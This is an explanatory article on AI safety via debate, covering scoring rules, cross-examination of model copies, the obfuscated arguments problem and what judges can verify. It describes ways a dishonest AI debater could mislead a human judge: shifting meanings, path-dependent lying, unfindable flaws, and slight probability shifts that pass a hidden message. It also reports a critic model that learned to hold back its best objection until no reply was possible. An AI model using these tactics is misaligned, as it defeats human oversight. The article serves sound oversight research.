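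Judging which answer is better also penalises some answers that are true but unhelpful. Filan, who grew up in Australia and lives in the United States, gave the example of someone asking whether he is Australian to find out where he lives. "Yes" would be true but misleading. Barnes warned that "better" can come to mean better for the world. A debater might then argue that the judge has a moral duty to pick their side, as some teams in American student debating do.

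### Paying to choose the next topic

When both debaters may propose a topic for the next round, the rules need a way to choose between the proposals. If the choice is random, a liar can propose the same question every time, and the debate may never reach a claim simple enough for the judge. Forcing a draw in this way is as harmful as winning because, as Barnes pointed out to Filan, a method that often ends in a draw is useless.

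Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters pay for the choice with a small part of their score. After each round, both say whether they are willing to pay:

- If neither is willing, the debate ends.
- If only one is willing, that debater pays and chooses the next topic.
- If both are willing, chance decides which of them pays and chooses.

Suppose a win is worth 1 point more than a loss, and a debater loses 0.05 points for each choice they make. An honest debater who needs six choices to reach the opponent's error loses 0.3 points and gains 1 point by winning. A dishonest debater who makes six choices looking for an error in a sound argument also loses 0.3 points but finds nothing. The penalty relies on the debaters knowing which of them is wrong, even though the judge does not.

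The fee cannot be very large, however, because honest debaters sometimes need many rounds. In a hundred-round debate, such as the one about primes with up to a hundred binary digits, a fee of 0.05 would total 5 points, far more than a win is worth. The fee would have to be below 0.01, and a liar could then divert the debate twenty times for less than 0.2 points. Paying also doesn't help an honest debater who knows that the opponent is wrong but not where the error is. They may pay repeatedly and still miss it.

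### What silence and concessions mean

Under these rules a debate can end because nobody wants to continue, which leaves the judge with unchallenged claims and conceded objections. In the 2020 rules, Barnes and colleagues told judges to make two assumptions when a debate ended before the depth limit. The first was that the judge would more likely than not have accepted any conceded objection if the debaters had argued about it. The second was that no other claim was open to an obvious objection that the judge would probably have accepted. These assumptions did not apply when a debate reached the depth limit, because the debaters could not have continued.

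The researchers were "pretty sure" that the assumptions were wrong. In their example, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning benefits from raising any objection that has a better than 10% chance of success, because the next round decides the whole debate. The honest debater benefits from challenging the objection only if they are more likely to win that round than to win after conceding the objection.

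Suppose, for illustration, that Bob is the liar and raises an objection that would succeed 15% of the time. If Alice challenges it, the objection decides the debate, and she wins 85% of the time. If conceding would only lower her chance of winning from 90% to 88%, she does better to concede. The judge then wrongly assumes that the objection is probably valid, although it would have failed 85% of the time.

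A debater's silence can also mislead the judge. A debater with a 10% chance of winning has reason to try almost anything, so if they raise no objection, there is probably no good one. A debater with a 90% chance may stay silent despite having a good objection, because raising one that would succeed 80% of the time isn't worth the risk. To interpret silence correctly, the judge would have to know how confident the debaters were. But the debaters' choices also depend on how they expect the judge to interpret them, and Barnes and her colleagues had no settled answer to this circular problem.

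Judges also had to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, and so treat anything both debaters agreed on as true. Barnes accepted that a transcript might not convince someone who doubts this assumption. The judge can say only that the conclusion follows if the unchallenged answers are correct. The researchers argued that the assumption is harmless if honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, because honesty is then the best strategy. During training, though, both debaters may be lying, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them no reason to become slightly more honest. Two copies of one model may also make the same mistake and agree on something false.

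A more direct approach is to reward debaters for conceding when they are wrong. Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a scoring system in which the judge assesses each statement in turn. A debater gains 1 point for an apparently decisive objection to the previous statement, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes loses no further points. In the essay's example, one AI system suggests that someone who has found $100 buy a kitten, and the other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten. The second has no honest answer, so it concedes.

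The penalty for a refuted lie has to be larger than the reward for a convincing one, because a debate may end before the opponent can refute it. Let *p* be the probability that the debate ends after any given statement. A convincing lie earns 1 point immediately, and the opponent gets to refute it with probability 1 − *p*. If the penalty were only 1 point, the lie would earn 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* points on average, so a debater would always gain by lying. With a penalty of 2 points, the lie earns 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is negative when *p* is less than one half.

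This game is no longer zero-sum, since the loser loses more than the winner gains. Vojtech Kovarik had argued against such changes because they can give debaters a common interest in keeping quiet. Suppose pointing out a flaw would increase a debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. If both sides lose when the judge is confused, the debater may prefer not to mention the flaw. Demski later added a note conceding that he had given little argument for abandoning the zero-sum rule. If a liar can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest from dishonest play under either system.

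### Relevance rules in formal dialogues

Philosophers wrote rules against evasion long before AI debate. According to *Argumentation Without Arguments* (2010), Charles Hamblin began the formal study of dialogue systems for argumentation in the early 1970s, and others, including Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe in 1995, developed it further. These systems are for real participants, human or artificial, who disagree and try to persuade each other, whereas Hintikka's opponents were mostly metaphorical.

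*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews this work. In its general description, a dialogue system has a protocol, which specifies the moves allowed at each point, effect rules, which specify how each utterance changes the participants' commitments, and rules for the outcome. The OpenAI protocol has an effect rule that makes a conceded objection part of the debater's own argument, so a debater who has accepted an objection cannot later argue as if it had never come up.

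Prakken's framework also defines relevance. Every move after the first must reply to a particular earlier move, so the dialogue forms a tree. The replies made so far determine whether the opening claim stands, and an attack is relevant only if it changes that status.

Suppose Bob has answered Alice's case for Alaska by showing that the fare is over budget. Her opening claim no longer stands, so her next attack has to restore it, for example by showing that Bob looked up the wrong date. She may not attack a remark of his that is unrelated to the fare. Bob gains nothing by adding that the lodge is full, because he is already ahead. If Alice defeats his point about the fare, the lodge becomes relevant and he may raise it.

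Prakken's rule keeps the debaters on topic but, unlike the OpenAI rules, lets them return to an earlier point and try another reply, so a dialogue may eventually cover most of the tree. The OpenAI rules permit only one path, which saves the judge time but gives Bob no second chance if he picks the wrong claim. Walton and Krabbe described both styles. Their permissive dialogues let people withdraw commitments and try several lines of argument, while their rigorous dialogues, modelled on Lorenzen's, hold the players to what they have said.

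Formal systems can enforce relevance because they record which move answers which. In ordinary language, someone has to judge whether a reply answers the challenge, and a skilled evader will make a change of subject look like an answer. However, Devereux and Reed point out in *Strategic Argumentation in Rigorous Persuasion Dialogue* that many formal dialogue games in effect use propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "if" and "not", which is not always expressive enough for artificial reasoning.

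### Unanswered points in competitive debate

By convention, judges in many student debate tournaments treat an unanswered argument as conceded, however weak it is. This rewards teams for making more arguments than their opponents can answer. If a speech contains ten arguments and the other team has time to answer only eight, the remaining two count as conceded. In American policy debate, in which two teams of two argue over a proposal, many speakers read aloud at around 300 words a minute.

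In policy debate, each speaker gives a long speech to build a case and later a shorter rebuttal, which may not introduce new arguments. The speaking order changes halfway through, so that the side defending the proposal speaks both first and last. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 essay by a former policy debater, recommends borrowing this format. In a recent project that trained one model to propose an answer and another to criticise it, the critic had learned to save its best objection for the final turn, when the other model could no longer reply.

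Two other former debaters, who have both worked on AI debate, were doubtful. David Africa replied that human debating shows more about how debate fails than how to make it work, because debaters adopt whatever habits judges reward, including fast speech and fashionable jargon. Ethan Elasky objected that each side in a human debate sets out its whole argument at the start, whereas the theory of AI debate is about arguments far too large to write out. If each side has to state its whole case first, debate can settle only questions whose answers have a proof short enough to present in full.

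For free-text debates, Elasky nevertheless suggested a version of the rule against surprises. Each side would state its full case at the start, and any later argument would have to respond directly to something new. In a debate that explores a tree, he preferred Barnes and Christiano's payments. If Bob makes a bad objection in what would have been the last round, Alice can pay for one more round to explain the flaw. Having both sides speak simultaneously would remove the advantage of seeing the other's statement first, but would not by itself stop them from saving their best arguments for the end.

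### Evidence spread over many claims

A debate that ends on one claim works well when a single error would refute the answer, but many good arguments are not like this. Suppose Alice has ten independent clues, each twice as likely to turn up if her answer is right as if Bob's is. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, all ten clues together raise the probability of hers to 99.9%, but a judge who looks at only one clue sees a weak case, with a probability of 67%.

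Alice can also lose the whole debate over a small part of her evidence. Suppose she says that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, many more than the majority she needs. Bob disputes one paper, and Alice challenges his objection. If the judge sides with Bob, Alice loses the debate under the 2020 rules. She should have conceded that paper and continued with the other 65. Conceding protects her only if she can tell which of her claims are weak and the judge understands that her conclusion holds without them.

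Knowledge gained from experience is particularly hard to defend claim by claim. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that has learned from many physics problems that it is usually better to think about energy than about forces. To defend this in a debate, the model would have to say how well each approach had worked in the first half of its training examples and in the second half, so that the opponent could challenge one of the figures. It is unlikely to have kept such detailed records. Its belief may be well founded, but no single example would convince a judge.

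*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a plan by researchers at Anthropic and New York University in which the judge assesses the whole argument. There is no tree of claims and no single point that must decide the debate. The judge, usually a person but sometimes a language model, trains on debates about questions whose answers the researchers already know. In a first test, which used a model as the judge, debaters argued about passages that the judge could not see, and the judge chose between two answers to each of 500 questions. It was right 73.1% of the time before training and 77.7% afterwards, while a similarly trained judge that saw only the questions and answers reached 67.0%. Each debater made one statement without seeing the other's, so the test provides little evidence about whether a judge can follow a dispute when a debater is trying to evade it.

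The researchers expected their approach to be less brittle than one that makes the whole debate depend on a single claim, but accepted that some questions would take an extreme amount of effort to settle and that others might become impossible to settle. A debate can also end without a decision if neither side makes a clear case.

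## Fixing what a claim means: cross-examination

Keeping a debate on one claim helps Bob only if the claim keeps its meaning. Suppose Alice says that Alaska is warm in June, and that if it is warm, you don't need a coat. If Bob disputes the first part, she says she meant warm by Alaskan standards, which it is. If he disputes the second, she says she meant warm enough for shirtsleeves, and nobody needs a coat in that weather. But neither meaning of "warm" makes both parts true.

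Barnes and colleagues describe a general pattern in which Alice argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two meanings. The first, X₁, is true but doesn't imply Y, and the second, X₂, implies Y but is false. They compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

The trick is much easier if Alice can explain what she meant after Bob picks a part, because she then needs only a sense *r* that makes each part *i* true, and *r* can differ from part to part (∀*i* ∃*r*). If she has to fix the sense before he picks, she needs a single *r* that makes every part true (∃*r* ∀*i*).

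When a claim has only two senses, Bob can ask which one Alice means before he picks. This doesn't work when a concept takes more text to pin down than the judge can read, because at least two senses remain whatever Alice adds. The judge can't simply rule against ambiguous statements, since honest debaters have the same character limit and will be ambiguous too. Recursion makes the problem worse because it isolates a small part of an argument and drops the context that showed what the words meant.

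### The iceberg

One of the OpenAI physics debates was about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater, here Alice, argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

Suppose the tub is full to the brim. The ice weighs 90 kilograms and has a volume of 100 litres, and the bubble holds 10 litres of air, all below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, here 90 litres (the air weighs almost nothing). At first, 80 litres of ice and 10 litres of air are under water. Once the air has escaped and water has filled the hole, 90 litres of ice are under water.

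| What "its displacement" covers | Before | After | "It increases" | "If it increases, the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | 80 litres | 90 litres | True | False |
| The ice and the air | 90 litres | 90 litres | False | True |

The ice sinks lower, but the total displacement stays the same and nothing spills. If Bob says the displacement hasn't increased, Alice talks about the ice alone, and if he says the water won't spill, she talks about the whole iceberg.

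Barnes and colleagues list other possible meanings of the terms. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could mean the volume of ice under water or the volume of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" could mean the force with which the iceberg presses down or its mass times gravity. These differ slightly because air buoys the iceberg up. The iceberg also displaces air.

Bob can try to explain the shift to the judge. The sentence that Barnes and colleagues suggest for this uses 222 of his 250 characters, and the judge has to compare what Alice is saying now with what she needed in an earlier round. Such explanations did not work reliably in practice, even though volume and displacement are fairly simple ideas. The researchers expected much more trouble with concepts that were new to the judge.

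### How cross-examination works

The OpenAI team's remedy was to let a debater question an earlier version of the opponent. It works as follows:

1. Bob picks something Alice wrote earlier and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. He puts the question to a copy of Alice as she was immediately after writing that passage. The copy knows nothing of what happened later.
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters.
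4. Bob may put the same question to several fresh copies, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
5. He quotes the question and answer in place of an argument of his own.

The judge reads only what Bob quotes, so the questioning itself takes none of the judge's time. Barnes told Filan that the rule in effect defines a statement's meaning as whatever the speaker would have said it meant right after making it.

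Unlike a person, a language model is easy to copy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that one can run several copies of the model, or query the same model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context (the text it receives as input).

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but an argument has far too many branches for that. Christiano discussed the problem with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge. Alice must then be ready to answer questions about any part of her argument, but she writes down only the answers Bob asks for.

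### Commit or contradict

In the iceberg debate, Bob asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only of ice. The copy of Alice doesn't know which part of the argument he wants to attack. It can reply in several ways:

- If it says "only the ice", Bob accepts that this displacement increases and attacks the next step, because the water spills only if the total increases.
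- If it says "the ice and the air", Bob attacks the claim that the whole iceberg sinks lower. The air doesn't sink, it escapes.
- If it refuses to answer or says that neither is right, Bob rephrases the question to meet its complaint. If it still won't answer, he shows the judge that Alice is being evasive.

Alice could also have no fixed answer. If each copy picks one of the two senses at random, ten copies all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512, so Bob will almost certainly have two conflicting answers to quote.

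A vague answer also limits what Alice can argue later. If a copy says that a claim C is badly framed and neither true nor false, Alice can't rely on C, because Bob will quote that answer. She has to say something definite at some point to make her case. Barnes and colleagues still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might get around the rule.

Cross-examination also works against lies that involve no ambiguous words. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes "path-dependent lying", in which a debater calls a proposition true on one path through the argument and false on another. A debate follows only one path, so the judge never sees both answers. In cross-examination, Bob gets an answer from a copy of the debater that doesn't know which path the debate has taken, and brings that answer back into the debate.

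Letting Bob choose which answer to quote can also hurt honest debaters. If an honest Alice words her answer badly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one bad answer in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A judge who sees only that answer may take it for a lie. The rule therefore favours honesty only if honest answers are much more consistent than dishonest ones.

In a long debate, Bob also has to predict Alice's answers, because he can't ask about everything. Barnes and colleagues assumed he could predict them, since both debaters are copies of one model and so each knows everything the other knows. A commenter on their write-up objected that two copies can spend their effort on different things. If they raced to solve separate puzzles, each would learn little about the other's. The reply was that the debaters would share activations as well as weights, like one network with two outputs,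 but that the details were uncertain.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Without cross-examination, debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE. The judge must be able to read the whole debate, so a computer with polynomial memory could work through all possible debates one at a time and find out who wins with perfect play.

This limit can show up as ambiguity. The debate about a long computation, in which Bob keeps picking the half with the error, fails if a state is too long for the judge to read, because Alice can then only describe the midpoint. Bob can still find the faulty half in the first round. Only one midpoint state follows from the start, and if only one leads to the result Alice claims, the two must differ in at least one bit. He asks her for that bit and attacks whichever half it contradicts. By the next round, the states at both ends are vague as well as the one in the middle. Huge numbers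 of midpoints may fit some reading of the first state or some reading of the last, even if none fits both, so Bob can't find the faulty half with a manageable number of questions.

With cross-examination, Alice's opponent can ask a copy of her from the start of the debate for any single bit of any state of the computation. If most copies give the same value for each bit, he can proceed as if she had written out the entire computation. He traces the error to one step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If Alice changes one of those bits to make the step look right, he quotes the copies' answers.

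According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). NEXP is like NP, except that the evidence for a "yes" answer can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger.

Tiling problems are among the hardest in NEXP. Suppose Alice claims that a certain set of tiles with coloured edges can cover a board of 2¹⁰⁰ by 2¹⁰⁰ squares so that touching edges always match. Nobody could write out or read such a tiling, which has about 10⁶⁰ squares. But Bob can ask one copy of Alice which tile lies on a given square, and ask another copy about the square next to it. Neither copy knows what he asked the other, so they can only give matching answers reliably if both work from the same tiling. If no valid tiling exists, any tiling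 they use must have two neighbouring tiles whose touching edges don't match. Bob can ask about those two squares, and the judge can see the mismatch by comparing the two tiles.

Separating the copies makes the difference. *Competition Adds Complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2007) discusses a related result about games in which team-mates cooperate but each sees only part of the situation. Deciding whether such a team has a strategy with a positive expected reward is also among the hardest problems in NEXP. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, the problem is even harder when two teams compete.

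The NEXP result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which Barnes told Filan was "a totally unreasonable assumption". To defend a true claim about the tiles, Alice has to know a valid tiling of 10⁶⁰ squares, and to refute a false one, Bob has to find the clash. The result therefore gives an upper limit on what perfect debaters could prove to a limited judge, but shows little about which questions real models can settle.

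### Cross-examination between limited debaters

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved a more modest result for debaters with limited computing power. Suppose a computation takes *T* steps, some of which may require a person's judgement. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step using only the entries it depends on. Writing everything down has the same effect as questioning separate copies, because Alice fixes all her answers before she learns which step Bob will challenge.

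The honest debater needs to run the computation only once, which takes slightly more than *T* units of time, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge's work hardly grows with *T*. Under the halving method, the judge instead checks a complete state of the computation in every round, or about twenty states for a million steps.

This theorem covers far less than NEXP. It applies only to reasoning that the debaters can carry out in full and that a person could in principle check by reading all of it. Reasoning about a legal contract thousands of pages long might qualify, but a claim about 10⁶⁰ tiles would not.

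For questions on which people's judgements vary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice state a probability at each step, such as a 75% chance that a person would say a study of caffeine and learning has a clear flaw. A random draw with that probability then determines the answer, and the debate moves on. The draw uses cross-examination: each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other debater, and they add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. Neither copy knows the other's number, so the result is random as long as one debater is honest. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks a number of people.

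Bob has to allow some margin between Alice's probabilities and his own because his estimates are imprecise, and Alice can use that margin. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which Alice also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She shifts all her probabilities slightly in a direction that depends on this second claim. In the most tolerant case they consider, Bob objects when her figure differs from his by at least 1/300, or 0.33 percentage points. A shift of less than 1/2400 barely affects her chance of winning.

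The information Alice passes on this way grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift. With a shift of 1/2400, she needs 2400² steps, or almost six million, up to a constant factor, to reveal most of what she wants to convey. This is slow, but each step of the computation produces only one bit, so a long debate could be enough.

Holland and colleagues suggest also letting Bob object when Alice's probabilities have been off in the same direction, on average, over many recent steps. With a window of 256 steps, this would catch a steady shift of 1/2400. They prove that an honest and correct Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who keeps up such a shift wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to check every step in the window instead of one. Because the check uses only the average, it would miss a shift that alternates between up and down in a pattern that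 a reader could decode.

### Versions for human debaters

The OpenAI researchers wanted to test cross-examination with people, so they needed rules that would give human debaters the same incentives without copying them.

The first substitute was backtracking. If Alice's answer to a question about an earlier round surprises Bob, the debate returns to that round. Alice confirms her answer, and the debaters replay everything from there, so Bob can choose his moves knowing what she will say. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each debater must have been able to predict all the answers they needed from the other, which is equivalent to a commitment. The method relies on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back. In the worst case, the debate would take exponentially long.

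The second substitute uses teams of two. Alice's and Bob's partners leave the room while the two of them debate. Both debaters may write notes about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If Bob suspects that one of Alice's answers depends on what has happened since the passage he asked about, he can challenge it:

1. Alice's partner reads the debate and the notes up to that passage, and answers the same question.
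2. Bob's partner reads the whole debate so far and both answers, without knowing who gave which.
3. Bob's partner guesses which answer came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins the debate.

If Alice has adjusted her answer to suit the later debate, the two answers should differ in a way that Bob's partner can recognise. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version, and commenters on the write-up soon found problems with it. Bob's partner can guess blindly and be right half the time, so a team with a 10% chance of winning can raise that chance to 50% by making a baseless challenge, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. One commenter called this a fatal flaw, because a baseless challenge should almost never succeed.

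The rules also didn't say what should happen if the two answers matched. If such a challenge lapsed, a team could use it to let the absent partner read the debate. If each debate allowed only one challenge, a dishonest team could use it up early.

One commenter proposed restricting the questions to "yes" or "no", with Bob winning outright if Alice and her partner disagreed. This removes the guesswork in comparing answers, but Bob could then ask something so obscure that two honest people would probably answer differently. Alice's team could also agree to say "yes" to everything, although Bob might word a question so that "yes" helped his case. Another commenter defended the original version, pointing out that a person can tell when a difference matters. For example, "dog" and "canine" are different words but usually the same answer.

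### A game that may have no equilibrium

Barnes and colleagues had a deeper worry about the game itself. A lying Alice wants her copies to agree, so that Bob can't quote a contradiction. She also doesn't want him to predict their answers, so that he can't choose the right part to attack. But Bob is a copy too, and whatever lets her copies agree without communicating also lets him predict them.

They illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and neither team can make secret plans. If a team always plays rock, the other team can predict this and play paper. If its members each choose at random, they make the same move only a third of the time. A team therefore does better to settle on one move, but every such move loses to another, so the game has no equilibrium (a state in which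 neither team would gain by changing its strategy).

The researchers thought, but did not prove, that debate with cross-examination had no equilibrium either, and that models trained on it might behave strangely or never converge. An honest debater who can win with fixed, predictable answers has no reason to hide them, so the problem should be worst where honesty doesn't reliably win. That could be the case most of the time early in training, when both debaters are unskilled.

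### Cross-examination with language models

The evidence that cross-examination helps in practice comes mainly from OpenAI's debates between people. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it seemed promising in several examples but gave no success rates, and Barnes told Filan that she was more pleased with it than with any other rule. Later work has mostly developed the theory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses cross-examination as a theoretical improvement, separately from its review of experiments with people and language models, and Holland and colleagues' results are mathematical.

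*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which debaters can also inspect the internal workings of their opponent's earlier copies. If the inspection tools are good enough, this might help Bob predict Alice's answers, or show that a copy is hiding something.

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends the simpler form of cross-examination used in American policy debate. After every long speech, an opponent questions the speaker for three minutes and can use the time to expose errors and bad citations. This questioning can also show that a claim is vague. But the speaker remembers the whole debate and can adapt each answer to it, so this form lacks the main advantage of the OpenAI rule, which is that the person answering doesn't know which answer would be convenient.

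In reply to that essay, David Africa reported that AI debaters tend to be too eager to agree, which could be a particular problem for cross-examination. If Bob asks one copy of an honest Alice whether she meant only the ice, and another whether she meant the ice and the air, both may say yes. He could then quote a contradiction that his own wording created.

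## When neither debater can find the false part

Recursion and cross-examination hold Alice to one claim with one meaning, but they help Bob only if he picks a false claim. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano coined the term "obfuscated arguments problem" for cases in which neither debater knows which claim is false.

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false. Only a few steps are wrong, but neither debater knows which, and there are too many to check. Alice's copies can answer every question clearly and consistently, so Bob has no unclear or inconsistent answer to quote from cross-examination.

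Irving and others had warned years earlier that the best moves in a debate might be too hard to compute. The new finding was that people playing the dishonest debater could often create this problem using ordinary language.

### A number whose factors nobody can find

A computer can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding any of its factors. If an odd number *n* is prime, then 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal that its factors are 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody has published a comparably fast way to find the factors.

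Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. If it were composite, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. For 91, the ranges could be 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9, and Bob would quickly find the 7. For RSA-2048, he knows that exactly one of her statements is false, but neither of them knows which. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 essay, describes how recursion fails here because Bob would have to search all of any range he picked to be sure whether it contained a factor.

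If Bob could always pick the right range, he could factor the number. When Alice splits the disputed range in half each time, he would reach the factor after 1,024 correct choices. A debater who can't factor RSA-2048 therefore can't reliably refute Alice's argument by recursion, although he can run the Miller–Rabin test and see that her conclusion is false.

Bob can present the test as his own argument, with a proof that it never mistakes a prime for a composite. But Alice can then reply that one of the steps in his proof must be wrong and she doesn't know which, just as he says about her ranges.

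Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would defeat a real debate. Bob might persuade the judge that the proof is easy enough for Alice to have found any mistake in it, whereas nobody could expect him to find the factor. Her failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for his side. The problem arises when Bob can't make this case, either because it isn't true or because he knows it only from experience that he can't explain. Mathematicians can also overlook a flaw for years, as they did with Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem, which stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

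### The odds of a blind challenge

Suppose Alice supports her claim with *q* parts, exactly one of them false, then supports the false part the same way, and so on for *d* rounds. If Bob picks at random, he has a 1/*q* chance of picking the false part each round, so his chance of reaching the false claim at the end is 1/*q*<sup>*d*</sup>.

| Parts in each round | Rounds | Bob's chance of reaching the false claim |
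|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 27 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1 in 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

The last row is the argument about RSA-2048, with two ranges in each round. Partial knowledge helps Bob a great deal. With four parts and five rounds, if he can rule out two parts in every round, his chance rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 32.

Repeating the debate is an inefficient remedy. With four parts and five rounds, Bob needs 3,067 debates for a 95% chance of reaching the false claim. That is about three times the number of possible final claims, because random debates often end on the same one, so the judge would do better to read all 1,024 claims.

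The judge also learns almost nothing from a single debate. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that all 1,024 final claims are true and a 50% chance that exactly one is false. If a randomly chosen claim turns out to be true, the probability that all of them are true rises only to 50.02%.

Choosing claims more cleverly does not help much if Bob and the judge can learn about a final claim only by looking it up. A result by Li and colleagues implies that, for a conjunction of this size, Bob and the judge must together look up at least 820 of the 1,024 claims to be right 90% of the time.

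Random checks are much more likely to find a flaw when a false conclusion requires many false claims. If 10% of the final claims were false, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws.

### The physics arguments

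As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree in which every claim rests on the claims below it. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the mistake except by checking every claim, and at the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

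A reader pointed out that in the ball example, the honest debater doubted every part equally. Someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have given the same probabilities. The honest debater knew enough physics to reject the conclusion, but that knowledge did not help locate the error.

For comparison, the researchers wrote out parts of two honest arguments. Less than half of the first argument took around 30 claims. The debaters hardly disagreed about the final claims. Where they differed most, one gave a probability of about 100% and the other 96%.

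If the judge sides with the debater whose stated confidence in a claim is closer to the judge's own, the judge must be more than 98% sure of the claim to prefer 100% to 96%, and more than 99% sure to prefer 100% to 98%. Barnes and Christiano estimated that judges would often have to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

If each of 30 independent claims is 99% likely to be true, there is a 74% chance that all of them are true. If each is 96% likely, that chance falls to 29%. A judge whose estimates are off by three percentage points could therefore accept an argument that is probably wrong or reject one that is probably right.

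The second honest argument, about three icebergs, had more than 20 claims, and only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. If the debate had ended on one particular claim, the honest debater would probably have lost, because the claim's author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. Repairing it would have meant restructuring that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg.

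These examples show that such arguments can be built, but not how often they would deceive judges. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They thought language models might be better than people at this kind of deception.

### Why honest arguments look the same

If obfuscated arguments had some recognisable feature, judges could simply reject them. Barnes and Christiano considered two candidates.

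Alice's argument differs from the reasoning that led her to her answer, but this is often true of honest experts too. A physicist may see the answer at once by using a shortcut that took years to learn. To convince a layperson, the physicist has to justify the shortcut or do without it, and either way the argument no longer resembles the original reasoning.

Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every step, but honest arguments are often like this too when they are written for someone who lacks the expert's concepts.

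The judge therefore hears much the same thing whether Alice is honest or her argument is obfuscated. Alice says each step is very probably right, and Bob says there must be a mistake somewhere. The steps the judge checks are all correct in the first case and almost all correct in the second.

A reader suggested the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. The researchers agreed this was the obvious next step, but expected the debater's reasons to be hard to defend because they may come from experience, like a physicist's sense that one approach will get messy.

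### What bounded debaters can verify

If the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, and debate with cross-examination can settle any question in NEXP. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which most researchers believe is far smaller.

The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, gives Arthur a proof. Arthur has to check it in polynomial time, and he may toss coins to decide what to check. If the answer is "yes", some proof must have more than a 2/3 chance of convincing him. If the answer is "no", every proof must have less than a 1/3 chance. The proof must be short enough for Arthur to read in the time he has, but he may be unable to find it himself.

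The limit follows from the judge's reliance on Bob. If Bob doesn't have time to find a flaw, his failure to find one is no evidence that the argument is sound. If he does have time, he could have played Arthur and checked the argument himself. Barnes and Christiano observe that with this much computing power, both debaters could write out their entire proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for flaws, making the rules of recursion unnecessary.

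This falls well short of the original aim, which Barnes described to Filan as knowing everything the model knows. If a model recommends a plan because the plan would give it power, people should be able to find that out. But experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. A model that knows its plan's consequences in this way could not demonstrate them in a debate, even if it were honest.

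### Writing the whole argument out

A reader of the 2020 update proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate and then quote from each other's. The researchers replied that this would work and was close to how they imagined running debates in practice, but that it would not go beyond MA.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same idea in a protocol where Alice writes out the whole computation and the judge checks only the step Bob disputes. They call it doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

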